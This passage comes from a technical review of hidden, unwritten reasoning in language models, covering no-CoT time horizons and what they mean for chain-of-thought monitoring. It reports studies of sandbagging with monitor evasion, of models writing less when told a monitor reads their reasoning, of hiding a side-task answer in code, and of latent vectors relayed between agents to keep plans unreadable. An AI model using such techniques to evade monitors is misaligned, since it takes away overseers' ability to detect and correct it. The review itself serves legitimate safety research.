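| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
| Two facts added | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| Two facts added | Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| A letter in a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| A letter in a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

The count without a judge includes names in either Chinese or English, because both models often represent a concept in Chinese while working on an English question.

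On DeepSeek V3's two-fact questions, the judge, Sonnet, scored 82.3% with its full list but 36.4% when the researchers left only the numbers, so it had been relying on words such as the names of elements. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, Sonnet still named both correct numbers 39.2% of the time, presumably because it saw words like "tungsten" and supplied 74 from its own knowledge. The question already contains the word "tungsten", so some of the judge's success is weak evidence of hidden computation.

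The equations give cleaner evidence because their variable names are meaningless, so the judge has no context to draw on. Even without a judge, the hidden value is among the top two numbers 82% of the time.

### A different picture in Qwen

Baherwani and colleagues probed the hidden states of Qwen3-235B as it counted the variables in a piece of code. Animal names work better than Fibonacci numbers as filler on this task. A probe on the average of the filler's hidden states across all positions predicted the right answer up to 70% of the time with animal names and about 55% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. Probing any single position revealed nothing useful.

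They also transplanted hidden states from runs with animal names into runs with Fibonacci numbers. This recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy in the lowest 30 or so layers, and none from layer 70 up. Recovery is expected in the bottom layer, where a hidden state holds little more than the token itself, so the transplant mostly puts the animal names back. The lack of recovery higher up suggests that the rest of the model has already received the useful information from the filler by layer 70.

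Qwen's multiplication results fit the relay explanation less well. One gain remained even when the researchers stopped the filler from attending to the question (see the previous section). When they blocked other paths one at a time, no single path accounted for the benefit, and the results differed between kinds of filler. The relay in DeepSeek V3 may therefore be only one of several ways filler helps.

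### How a two-layer model multiplies

Gradual removal leaves no extra positions to inspect, but it works in models small enough to analyze in detail. Bai and colleagues used it to train a model with two layers and four attention heads per layer, which then multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy.

Number the digits from the right, starting at zero, so that 12 has a₀ = 2 and a₁ = 1, and 34 has b₀ = 4 and b₁ = 3. Each digit c_k of the answer comes from a running sum:

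ĉ_k = Σ_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + ⌊ĉ_{k−1}/10⌋, and c_k = ĉ_k mod 10.

For 12 × 34, these are the column sums from the earlier example with the carries added: 8, 10 and 4.

In the first layer, each attention head picks out a pair of digits, one from each number, and stores information about the pair at the current position. In the second layer, the position that produces an answer digit attends to the positions that store the pairs it depends on. For example, the answer digit c₂ depends on the products a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, and on the lower products through the carry. The first layer stores the pair a₂ and b₀ at the position of b₀ in the question, and the other two pairs at the position of b₂. Bai and colleagues describe the pattern as a tree, with digits at the bottom, pairs in the middle and the answer digit at the top.

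The stored information is a weighted sum of the two digits' vectors, αA_i + (1 − α)B_j, so different pairs have different sums and later parts of the model can distinguish them. Near the output, the ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagonal face and the odd digits on the other. A model trained on answers alone shows no such pattern.

The tree groups the digit products by column, whereas the written steps for 12 × 34 add 48 and 360. Bai and colleagues reverse-engineered only part of the model, so it may also compute some of the written values. But reading the training chains would not have revealed how the finished model gets its answers.

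### Why ordinary training misses this method

The same small model, trained only on questions and answers, soon learns the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later c₂, but it never learns c₃ to c₆. It gets about 81% of individual digits right but almost no whole answers, and does no better even after 60 passes through the data.

The middle digits are the hardest because they depend on so much of the question. c₀ depends on one digit product, while c₃ depends on ten of the sixteen, including those that affect it through carries. Bai and colleagues changed single digits in the question and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the model trained on answers alone, some digits that should affect the middle of the answer had little effect there. A probe for ĉ_k also made much larger errors in this model than in the one trained by gradual removal. Errors on the middle digits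 still provided a training signal, but training had converged on a solution that lacked some of the necessary connections.

To test this explanation, the researchers gave the model a hint about the running sums. They added a second term to the loss,

L = L_answer + λ · (1/2) Σ_h (1/8) Σ_k (w_h · o_{h,k} − ĉ_k)²,

where o_{h,k} is the output of attention head h at answer digit k, and w_h is a trained vector that turns this output into a number. The sums cover two heads in the second layer and all eight answer digits. With this term the model reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing a written step, and it developed a similar tree. So the model needs a training signal that points it towards the right partial results, and written steps are only one way to provide it.

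*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that distant digits depend on one another only because the numbers are written in a single line, so the difficulty is not inherent to multiplication. On a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each step needs only nearby values, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. The grid may be the better design for a multiplier, but language models read text in a line, so they still face the problem that Bai and colleagues describe.

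### The shortcut objection

The multiplication tree gives the right answer for any pair of four-digit numbers. Other hidden methods work only on some inputs, and Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* that language models mostly rely on these.

Suppose a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b. A model can find c step by step, computing a = 8, then b = 5, then c = 9. It can also ignore the variables and add up the numbers with their signs as written, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, which also gives 9. If the second equation is b = 3 − a instead, this shortcut gives the wrong answer, because the signs of 6 and 2 have to change.

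Lin and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems like these, with all arithmetic modulo 23. When the equations always came in the order of calculation, the model solved every problem with up to five steps, the most it had trained on, and nearly 90% of those with seven. In this case, transplants showed that the hidden steps matched the written ones. The model stored each result at the end of its equation and used it in higher layers for the next equation.

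When the equations were in random order during training, average accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%. The model got at least 90% right when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% or less when one did, and 5% or less when more than one did.

Larger models showed the same weakness. When GPT-4o answered three-step problems without written reasoning, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as more equations subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems with no such equations than on three-step problems with two.

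The evidence for these larger models comes only from their answers, and the models date from 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 later got 47% of Greenblatt's nested expressions right without filler, even though many of the expressions subtract whole bracketed results. The intermediate values in DeepSeek V3's equations are also hard to explain if the model only adds up signed numbers. The shortcut objection therefore seems too strong as a general account of newer models, but it is a good reason not to infer hidden steps from a correct answer.

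### Steps that run out of layers

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, probed the Mistral 7B model that Deng and colleagues had trained on word problems by gradually removing the reasoning steps. The test problems were chains such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2. At the last position of the prompt, each step's value became readable in a higher layer than the one before it. With five steps, the last two values did not appear even by the final layer. In Qwen2.5-72B, which had no such training and had to answer at once, Yu could read the first value and the final answer but almost nothing in between.

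| Steps | Mistral (%) | Mistral, equations reversed (%) | Qwen (%) | Qwen, equations reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.2 | 13.7 | 99.8 | 89.0 |
| 4 | 31.9 | 4.7 | 83.2 | 41.9 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 65.2 | 14.9 |

Yu concludes that Qwen guesses from experience rather than working through the steps. But the probe read only the last position, so it would have missed any results Qwen stored at the end of each equation, as Lin and colleagues' model did. The Mistral result is firmer because the probe did find the steps there. They were fragile, though, since reversing the equations left only the starting value readable.

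### What latent tokens hold

Latent tokens lift the limit on layers, so a model that uses them has room for a longer hidden chain. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested whether CODI builds one. They trained a three-layer version to repeat the calculation

s_t = s_{t−1} x_t + 1 (mod 50).

With two or three steps, the intermediate values appear in the latent tokens, while the last input goes straight to the answer position. With four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values are readable.

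The arithmetic lets the model skip some early steps. If x_t = 10, previous values of 7 and 12 both give 21, so the model doesn't need to know which it was. A prime modulus removes this shortcut, because different values multiplied by the same nonzero number always give different results. With a prime modulus, the readable steps mostly vanished and accuracy dropped. So CODI had not learned to run a long chain, even though its architecture allows one.

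Liang and Pan also found a value that was readable but apparently unused. In the two-step task, they could read the intermediate value with the lens at all six latent tokens. But after they corrupted an input, restoring the correct hidden states brought back the right answer only at the marker before the latent tokens and at the first two latent tokens.

On logic puzzles, the latent tokens may do nothing. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, cut the latent reasoning short in CODI and Coconut and found that the models almost always gave the same answers with no latent tokens. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* reports the same for Coconut, which reached 96.6% accuracy without them. Coconut's advantage over models trained on answers alone more likely comes from having trained on written steps than from using latent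 tokens to search several paths at once, as earlier work suggested it does.

On GSM8K, by contrast, the models do need their latent tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the top ten tokens at each latent position for the numbers in a known correct solution, and also allowed numbers from the question as inputs. They found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of wrong ones. When they searched for solutions to other problems, they found them at most 8% of the time.

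The researchers also devised a way to recover a chain of reasoning without a known solution. Suppose a question involves three crosswords at 10 minutes each, and a latent token reads "30". If the researchers change the three to six, the token should read "60". For GPT-2 trained with Coconut, they could recover a whole chain for 67% of correct answers when every step had to pass three such checks, and for 93% when one check was enough. They do not claim that the model uses these chains to reach its answer.

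### From numbers to plans

Most of these models learned from written solutions, which may be why their hidden steps are readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that models that learn latent reasoning without such solutions may be harder to read. This happened with Deng and colleagues' 2023 system, whose hidden vectors became unreadable once training rewarded only correct answers.

The tasks also make decoding easier because each has a few intermediate results, most of which fit in a single token, and researchers know what those results should be. Brauer and colleagues chose their tasks for this reason. They note that their decoder cannot detect computation in attention patterns or in directions that don't correspond to words. The decoder also needs the full hidden states, which outsiders cannot get for closed models.

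Some evidence suggests that lenses can pick up more than numbers and names. Gurnee and colleagues used a lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found words for judgements the model had not written down, for example that code contained a bug or that a search result contained planted instructions. When they suppressed the part of the hidden states that their lens reads, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This suggests that such reasoning often passes through states close to words.

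A plan is harder to recover than a list of words. Their lens returned "leverage" and "manipulation" in some safety tests, but those words could appear whether a model is considering blackmail, rejecting it or noticing it in someone else's email. An auditor would also need to know how the concepts relate to one another and what the model intends to do with them. The arithmetic experiments don't have this problem because, once the numbers are known, there is usually only one sensible way to combine them.

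## How much frontier models reason without writing

Researchers have so far decoded hidden steps only in short problems, mostly arithmetic or recall. To track how large a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, researchers estimate its no-CoT time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it without chain-of-thought.

### Turning scores into minutes

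The method comes from Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They developed it for software tasks on which models could reason in writing. Each task has a human solve time t, and a model's success rate usually falls as t grows. Researchers fit a logistic curve to the success rate against the logarithm of t, which can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here h is the horizon, the value of t at which P is one half, and k sets how steeply success falls as t increases. With h = 3 minutes and k = 1, a model would solve 75% of one-minute tasks, 50% of three-minute tasks and 25% of nine-minute tasks.

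In December 2025, Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* reported time horizons for models solving mathematics problems without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling every nine months. The human times were estimates from Opus 4.5 itself. With its written reasoning switched on, it estimated how long each problem would take the median participant in the AIME, an American school competition. Greenblatt thought the estimates looked roughly reasonable but would have preferred to correct them with real measurements.

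Errors in the time estimates can distort the results in different ways. If every estimate is twice the true value, every horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. If the model overestimates the times for long problems more than for short ones, progress looks faster than it is, because the errors inflate later models' horizons more. A model might overestimate how long people need for a problem because the problem is hard for models, which would make the curve fit better than it should. The estimates also depend on the reference person, since most adults would need far longer than an AIME participant.

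### Forty-three benchmarks

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues summarise a much broader test from their paper *Think Fast*. They ran 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in ordinary text. Prompts and output-format restrictions kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

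Some benchmarks came with human solve times. For others, the researchers ran small trials in which people had a calculator, paper and pencil but no language model. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest, with examples of real human times in its prompt.

They also measured difficulty without relying on how long humans take. OpenAI's o3-mini, an older reasoning model, attempted each question eight times, and they used the number of tokens in its shortest successful reasoning as the measure of difficulty. They excluded questions that o3-mini never solved.

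| Measure of difficulty | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Doubling time (95% interval) | Projection for 2028 | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | about 3 minutes | 373 days (167–691) | about 7 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| o3-mini reasoning tokens | about 1,500 | 437 days (341–571) | about 3,700 | about 12,000 |

The token horizon measures how much text a model can do without, not its serial depth. GPT-5.5's horizon of 1,500 tokens therefore does not mean that it performs 1,500 sequential steps across its layers. Much of what a reasoning model writes is restating and checking, and some written steps can be computed in parallel. GPT-2 Small could fit a 246-token multiplication chain into 12 layers because most of that chain was parallel work.

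Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning, about half the 373 days found here. Ward and colleagues explain that the two trends diverge after GPT-4, when most of the gains came from models learning to reason in writing. The wide interval around 373 days barely includes 182, so the gap is uncertain. Still, when the researchers split the questions by subject, the doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days, all longer than 182. Greenblatt's nine-month doubling time falls within that range. The trend also stayed roughly the same when they dropped any single model or kept only questions with measured human times.

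The length of the horizon is much less certain than its growth. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from under one minute to about an hour. Ward and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound, partly because a reasoning model may do badly when forced to use an unfamiliar short format. They think three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether a scenario looks like a test, but probably not for complex long-term scheming.

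### A model that outgrew the test

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, researchers ran it on 37 of the same benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly without written reasoning.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
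| ARC-AGI-1 (inferring a rule from patterns) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 64 | 89 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (a number grid with arithmetic clues) | 3 | 15 |

On the benchmarks with one-token answers, the logistic fit puts Astra's horizon at 2.5 hours. This figure means little because the fitted curve is very flat. With a slope k of about 0.28, success falls only from 80% at one minute to 50% at 2.5 hours. Lowering the success rates near the middle of the curve by five percentage points would roughly halve the horizon.

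The researchers tried to constrain the curve by adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail all of them. This gave a horizon of 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. When they instead removed the benchmarks on which Astra's scores barely varied, the horizon was about 9 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

Critics objected that the imaginary failures largely determine this answer. Nobody has tested Astra on tasks longer than two hours, and its existing results suggest that it might solve about half of those that take two to four hours. A more cautious reading is that Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success depends so much on the kind of task. Among the sixteen benchmarks that allow a usable fit by themselves, the horizon ranges from about 15 seconds on KenKen to more than two hours on spotting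 sabotage in a record of an agent's actions, with a median of two or three minutes.

### Recall that looks like reasoning

Part of this spread arises because human time counts all the work a person has to do, while a model may already have memorised some of the results or, in the extreme case, the answer itself. If a student spends ten minutes deriving a formula that the model has read hundreds of times, the model's correct answer counts as ten minutes of hidden reasoning. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks include some factual recall and that their headline figure is therefore an imperfect measure of reasoning.

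Astra does poorly on fresh KenKen and Sudoku grids, which give a model almost nothing to recall. These puzzles also require long chains of deductions that depend on one another, so Astra's low scores could reflect the limit on serial steps as well as the lack of anything to recall. The benchmark results can't separate the two explanations.

Newly written questions at least rule out a memorised final answer. An informal test compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, most of which required chaining facts together. OpenAI's software reported zero reasoning tokens for both models. Belgrade's airport bears the name of an inventor, and one question has the model count the letters in that surname and then name the element with that atomic number. Other versions require the model to work out that the city is Belgrade.

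| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra (%) | Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100 | 30 |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| As above, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Each figure comes from only 20 or 50 attempts, but they show clearly enough that Astra can follow chains several links longer than Sol can. Astra still fails most of the time on a chain that a person who knew the facts could probably finish within two minutes. That failure rate is hard to reconcile with a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, unless the longer tasks Astra solves require fewer dependent steps or more recall than their human completion times suggest.

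### Better prediction, less need to write

At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how each stage of a model's development affects its no-CoT ability. They found that it improves with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, meaning the model as it stands after pretraining. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

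exp(−(1/N) Σ_i log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between eight equally likely tokens.

The link with hidden reasoning is plausible because pretraining mostly trains models to predict text without a chain of thought. If a web page goes straight from "12 × 34" to "408", a model can predict the 408 well only by computing it within a forward pass or remembering it. A model that gets better at predicting such text will also get better at answering without written steps.

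In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (5 December 2026), draganover collected further evidence for the relationship and urged every leading laboratory to publish its models' perplexities alongside their no-CoT horizons. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a summary on a site written by an AI, the post includes a check on 25 open-weight models. Barlark reports that the post's latest estimate of the no-CoT horizon is 25 minutes (range 15 to 50) for a model OpenAI uses internally, rising to an hour by 2027 if the trend continues. Ward and colleagues' trend would not have reached 25 minutes until 2030. The two estimates may not be strictly comparable, but going from 3 minutes to 25 takes about three doublings, or three years at the old rate.

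A correlation across models is weak evidence of cause, because newer models also tend to have more compute and more training of other kinds. OpenAI's record of its models' perplexities is a better test because the perplexities did not fall steadily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets the record as showing that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved greatly from GPT-5.3 onwards.

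No-CoT scores followed a similar pattern. In Greenblatt's tests on competition problems, GPT-4 solved 16.6% without filler and GPT-5.1 only 20.9%. GPT-5.2 reached 27.0%. On what appears to be nearly the same problem set, GPT-5.5 later solved 39% and Astra 77%. The years of slow progress, when OpenAI was improving its models mostly after pretraining by teaching them to reason in text, also help explain why the no-CoT horizon grew half as fast as the horizon with written reasoning.

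The match is imperfect, since GPT-5.2 gained six points over GPT-5.1 while perplexity hardly moved. The record may also be misleading. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the figures, and it measured perplexity on a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artifact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it.

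The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before their release, also reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). This finding concerns monitorability as a whole rather than no-CoT ability in particular.

### What looped layers may have added

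Lower perplexity may not account for all of Astra's jump. *Astra* (Reece, 2026) recounts that the news outlet The Information reported at the start of September 2026 that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looped layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, also doubts that looping is the cause. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), Raschka treats the architecture as rumour. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, Raschka argues that stronger models write shorter chains of thought because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, but people don't generally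 take this to mean that Sol is harder to interpret.

This plausibly explains why Astra writes less when it is allowed to reason in text, but not why it does so much better on the no-CoT tests, where it cannot write out any reasoning.

This case for looping depends on how far Astra departs from the earlier relationship with perplexity. Astra looked on trend in OpenAI's analysis, but OpenAI had included Astra when fitting the trend line, and an unusual point pulls a fitted line towards it. According to Barlark, draganover refitted the line without Astra, which then landed about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra landed about 8 standard deviations above the line on another.

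Deviations of that size are unlikely to be ordinary scatter. However, the unit is based on earlier models' distances from the line, and the line may not stay straight at perplexities that no earlier model had reached. The deviations suggest that something besides perplexity changed with Astra. Looping is the obvious candidate, but Astra could also differ in its data or later training. The cleanest test would be to train two models of Astra's size on the same data, one with loops and one without.

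OpenAI's assurance that Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4 is less comforting if looping helps with recall. Suppose a model recalls most facts in its lower and middle layers. In an ordinary transformer, if the third link of a chain becomes available only near the top, the layers that could supply the fourth have already run. A looped model can take the third link back through those layers on its second loop. This would fit Greenblatt's finding that Opus 4.5 could often follow four links when the facts were in its prompt but failed when it had to recall them. It would also fit Astra's results on the Belgrade question, but those results could also come from a model that had learned to recall facts earlier.

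It can't explain all of Astra's gain, since Astra also improved on tasks that involve little recall, such as ARC-AGI. Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes raise no-CoT reasoning, so the architecture is difficult to dismiss as a cause. No one outside OpenAI knows how much of the gain came from looping and how much from pretraining.

### Filler and deliberate internalization

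Filler tokens explain much less of the growth. Greenblatt estimates that repeating the problem adds about 0.4 doublings, and the gain from filler levels off at a similar size. This is a one-time gain, equal to roughly five months of progress at the rate that Ward and colleagues measured. Astra is 1.4 doublings above GPT-5.5 even on the low estimate of 8 minutes, and 2.7 doublings above it on the estimate of 19 minutes. Both comparisons use scores without filler, so filler did not contribute to either gap.

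The 0.4 figure may understate how much filler can help the newest models. On competition mathematics, counting to 500 before the answer raised Astra's score by 12 points, from 77% to about 89%. Opus 4.5 had gained about 6 points by counting to 300, from a much lower baseline. Astra's improvement over GPT-5.5 on the same problems was 38 points, about three times its gain from filler.

Astra also gained from filler on only a few tasks. The best gain on advanced science questions was under 4 points, and counting to 10 lowered accuracy by 14 points on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming.

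No laboratory is publicly known to have deliberately trained a frontier model to drop its written steps, by distillation or by gradual removal. Developers publish little about their training, so this is weak evidence that none has tried. But the published explanations for the rise in no-CoT ability do not require such training. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI repeats its commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. Gradual removal would be hard to reconcile with this commitment, because it trains the model on a chain that the developer has shortened. Training on answers alone, as Yu and colleagues did, leaves the chain untouched, so it might not break the commitment.

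Some laboratories have accidentally applied training pressure to written reasoning. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, describes how the models that graded results in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs could also see the chain of thought. Anthropic made a similar mistake while training several models, including Opus 4.6. Such grading may change what a model writes, but it doesn't specifically train the model to solve problems without writing.

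Internalization could also happen as a side effect of training on text that other models wrote. If a model reasons at length but only its answer is published, a later model that learns to predict the answer gets much the same training as the models in Yu and colleagues' experiments. So far there is little evidence that this matters for frontier models. Pachocki and colleagues link model-generated data to a different ability, controlling what the written reasoning shows.

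## What hidden reasoning does to chain-of-thought monitoring

As models get better at working without writing, one of the main arguments for being able to oversee them gets weaker. Korbak and colleagues made the case for chain-of-thought monitoring in 2025, and it rests on four premises:

1. The most severe harms, such as a model secretly sabotaging its developer or copying its own weights to an outside computer, take long planning in which later steps depend on earlier ones.
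2. A transformer can't do that much serial reasoning between written tokens, so it has to write some of it down.
3. People can understand what it writes, because the model learned to use words from human text.
4. A monitor that reads the text will therefore notice the plan.

A model may write out its reasoning because the task needs more sequential steps than its layers can perform, or because it tends to reason in writing. A monitor can catch misbehaviour in either case. But Korbak and colleagues warn that a chain of thought with no sign of misbehaviour is not strong evidence of safety if the model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning, since any harmful reasoning may have stayed in its hidden states.

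*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) builds this into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A developer would first show that the model has no dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, and then that monitoring can detect any that the chain of thought adds. Every gain in what a model can do without a chain of thought makes the first part harder to show.

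### Harm that takes little reasoning

Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection probably do, but other dangerous actions may not, especially as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work. For example, an agent with permission to delete a company's backups could do so with a single command, without difficult reasoning.

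Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, can be just as simple, because a model that knows the right answer only has to give a different one. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI told Astra to do this on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% of those by the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring system, which also sees the answers, caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model, presumably because a deliberate mistake looks like an accidental one.

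### What each method does to the need to write

When a model uses filler tokens, a monitor can read only dots, so it can't assume that the text reflects the computation. But filler tokens add too little serial depth to be of much use for hiding a long plan. They could help more with parallel work, such as weighing many small clues about whether a situation is a test. Meaningless tokens are also easy to spot, and a developer can remove them. It would be harder to deal with a model that wrote readable reasoning about one subject to hide silent work on another, but Baherwani and colleagues found no sign of this in their experiments.

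Gradual removal and distillation directly train a model to reason without writing out its steps. How much this matters for safety depends on what the developer trains the model to do silently. A monitor doesn't need to see a model's multiplication steps, but it would lose a great deal if an agent stopped writing out its plans. So far, these methods have worked far better on multiplication than on long, varied reasoning.

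Latent tokens remove the limit on how much serial reasoning a model can do without readable text. Redwood Research points out that hidden vectors can have the same effect when a model saves them as memories or sends them to other agents. The longest unreadable chain of reasoning then extends through every memory or agent that passes the vectors on. A group of models, each with an ordinary number of layers, could therefore carry out a long plan without putting any of it into words.

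### Necessary reasoning that leaves things out

A model that has to write out its reasoning may still leave out what the monitor is looking for. Emmons and colleagues were more optimistic in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). According to Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), they argued that earlier monitoring failures came from tasks the model could do without writing, so the text merely justified an answer it had already reached. In Emmons and colleagues' experiments, the model needed to write, and monitoring worked perfectly or nearly so.

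Bürger and colleagues then found failures on tasks that also require written reasoning. In one, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions on the basis of 22 facts about a patient. The researchers counted the chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without it. To test whether a fact such as the patient's sex influenced the diagnosis, they removed it from the prompt and sampled many new answers. If p₁ is the share of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the share without it, then the fact influenced at least

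R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers. For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex and 40% without it, R is 20%. A chain of thought that a monitor can rely on should show the fact's influence at least that often.

Sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on average, and another entry in the record, about the hormone thyroxine, influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never showed either influence. When the researchers kept reasoning that the model had written without seeing the fact and inserted the fact just before the answer, it had only about 7% (sex) or 14% (thyroxine) of its usual effect, so most of the influence must have come through the written reasoning, even though the text didn't reveal it.

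These slight biases in small models on harmless tasks are far from a hidden plan. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when a model has to spend many consecutive forward passes mainly on what the monitor is meant to detect. If they are right, a monitor could detect a long plan but might miss whatever biased the model towards it.

OpenAI tested something close to a long hidden plan by giving Astra programming tasks, each with a secret side task of solving a maths problem and hiding the answer in the code. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so it could not solve them without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected the side task every time. This is the best evidence that the central part of the argument still holds for a current model. However, the test favoured the monitor because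 it had to detect irrelevant mathematics, and planning subtle sabotage might look much more like ordinary engineering.

### How monitoring got harder with Astra

In other tests, OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty or nearly so. The difference narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in two kinds of test. One used health questions in which the patient expresses an opinion. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but Astra's written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, much as Qwen's did in the thyroid task.

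Nobody had asked Astra to hide anything in those tests, but two other abilities would help a model that was trying to. The first is controlling its own reasoning text. OpenAI tested this by giving its models instructions, for example to avoid certain words in the chain of thought. Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The second is solving problems without writing out the reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated Astra's no-CoT time horizon on mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for Sol, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

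In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. When it also told Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, Astra wrote much less, and the monitor missed more of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to misbehave or evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

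### Pressure to write less

Developers want less written reasoning because it saves time and money, but a general-purpose model would need internalization training for each kind of task. Full internalization therefore looks most attractive for narrow jobs that a company runs millions of times, such as judging chatbot replies. Latent tokens and looped layers could help with many tasks at once, which probably makes them more attractive for a frontier model. Developers would also lose some benefits of written reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues note can help them find bugs in their tests and notice when a model has memorised the answers.

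A simpler way to save tokens is to reward a model for reaching correct answers with shorter reasoning. The model can shorten its reasoning by cutting repetition or by doing some steps without writing them out, so this training partly resembles stepwise removal. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. After 200 training steps, its average chain of thought on advanced science questions shrank from 71 sentences to 24. A language model rated each chain from 0 to 4 on whether it contained all the reasoning behind the answer, and on whether a person could follow it. The combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

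The model's text shrank by two-thirds but its score fell by only 8%, so most of the text it dropped was probably unnecessary. The judge's scores may be too high, though, because a strong judge model can fill in a missing step without flagging the gap.

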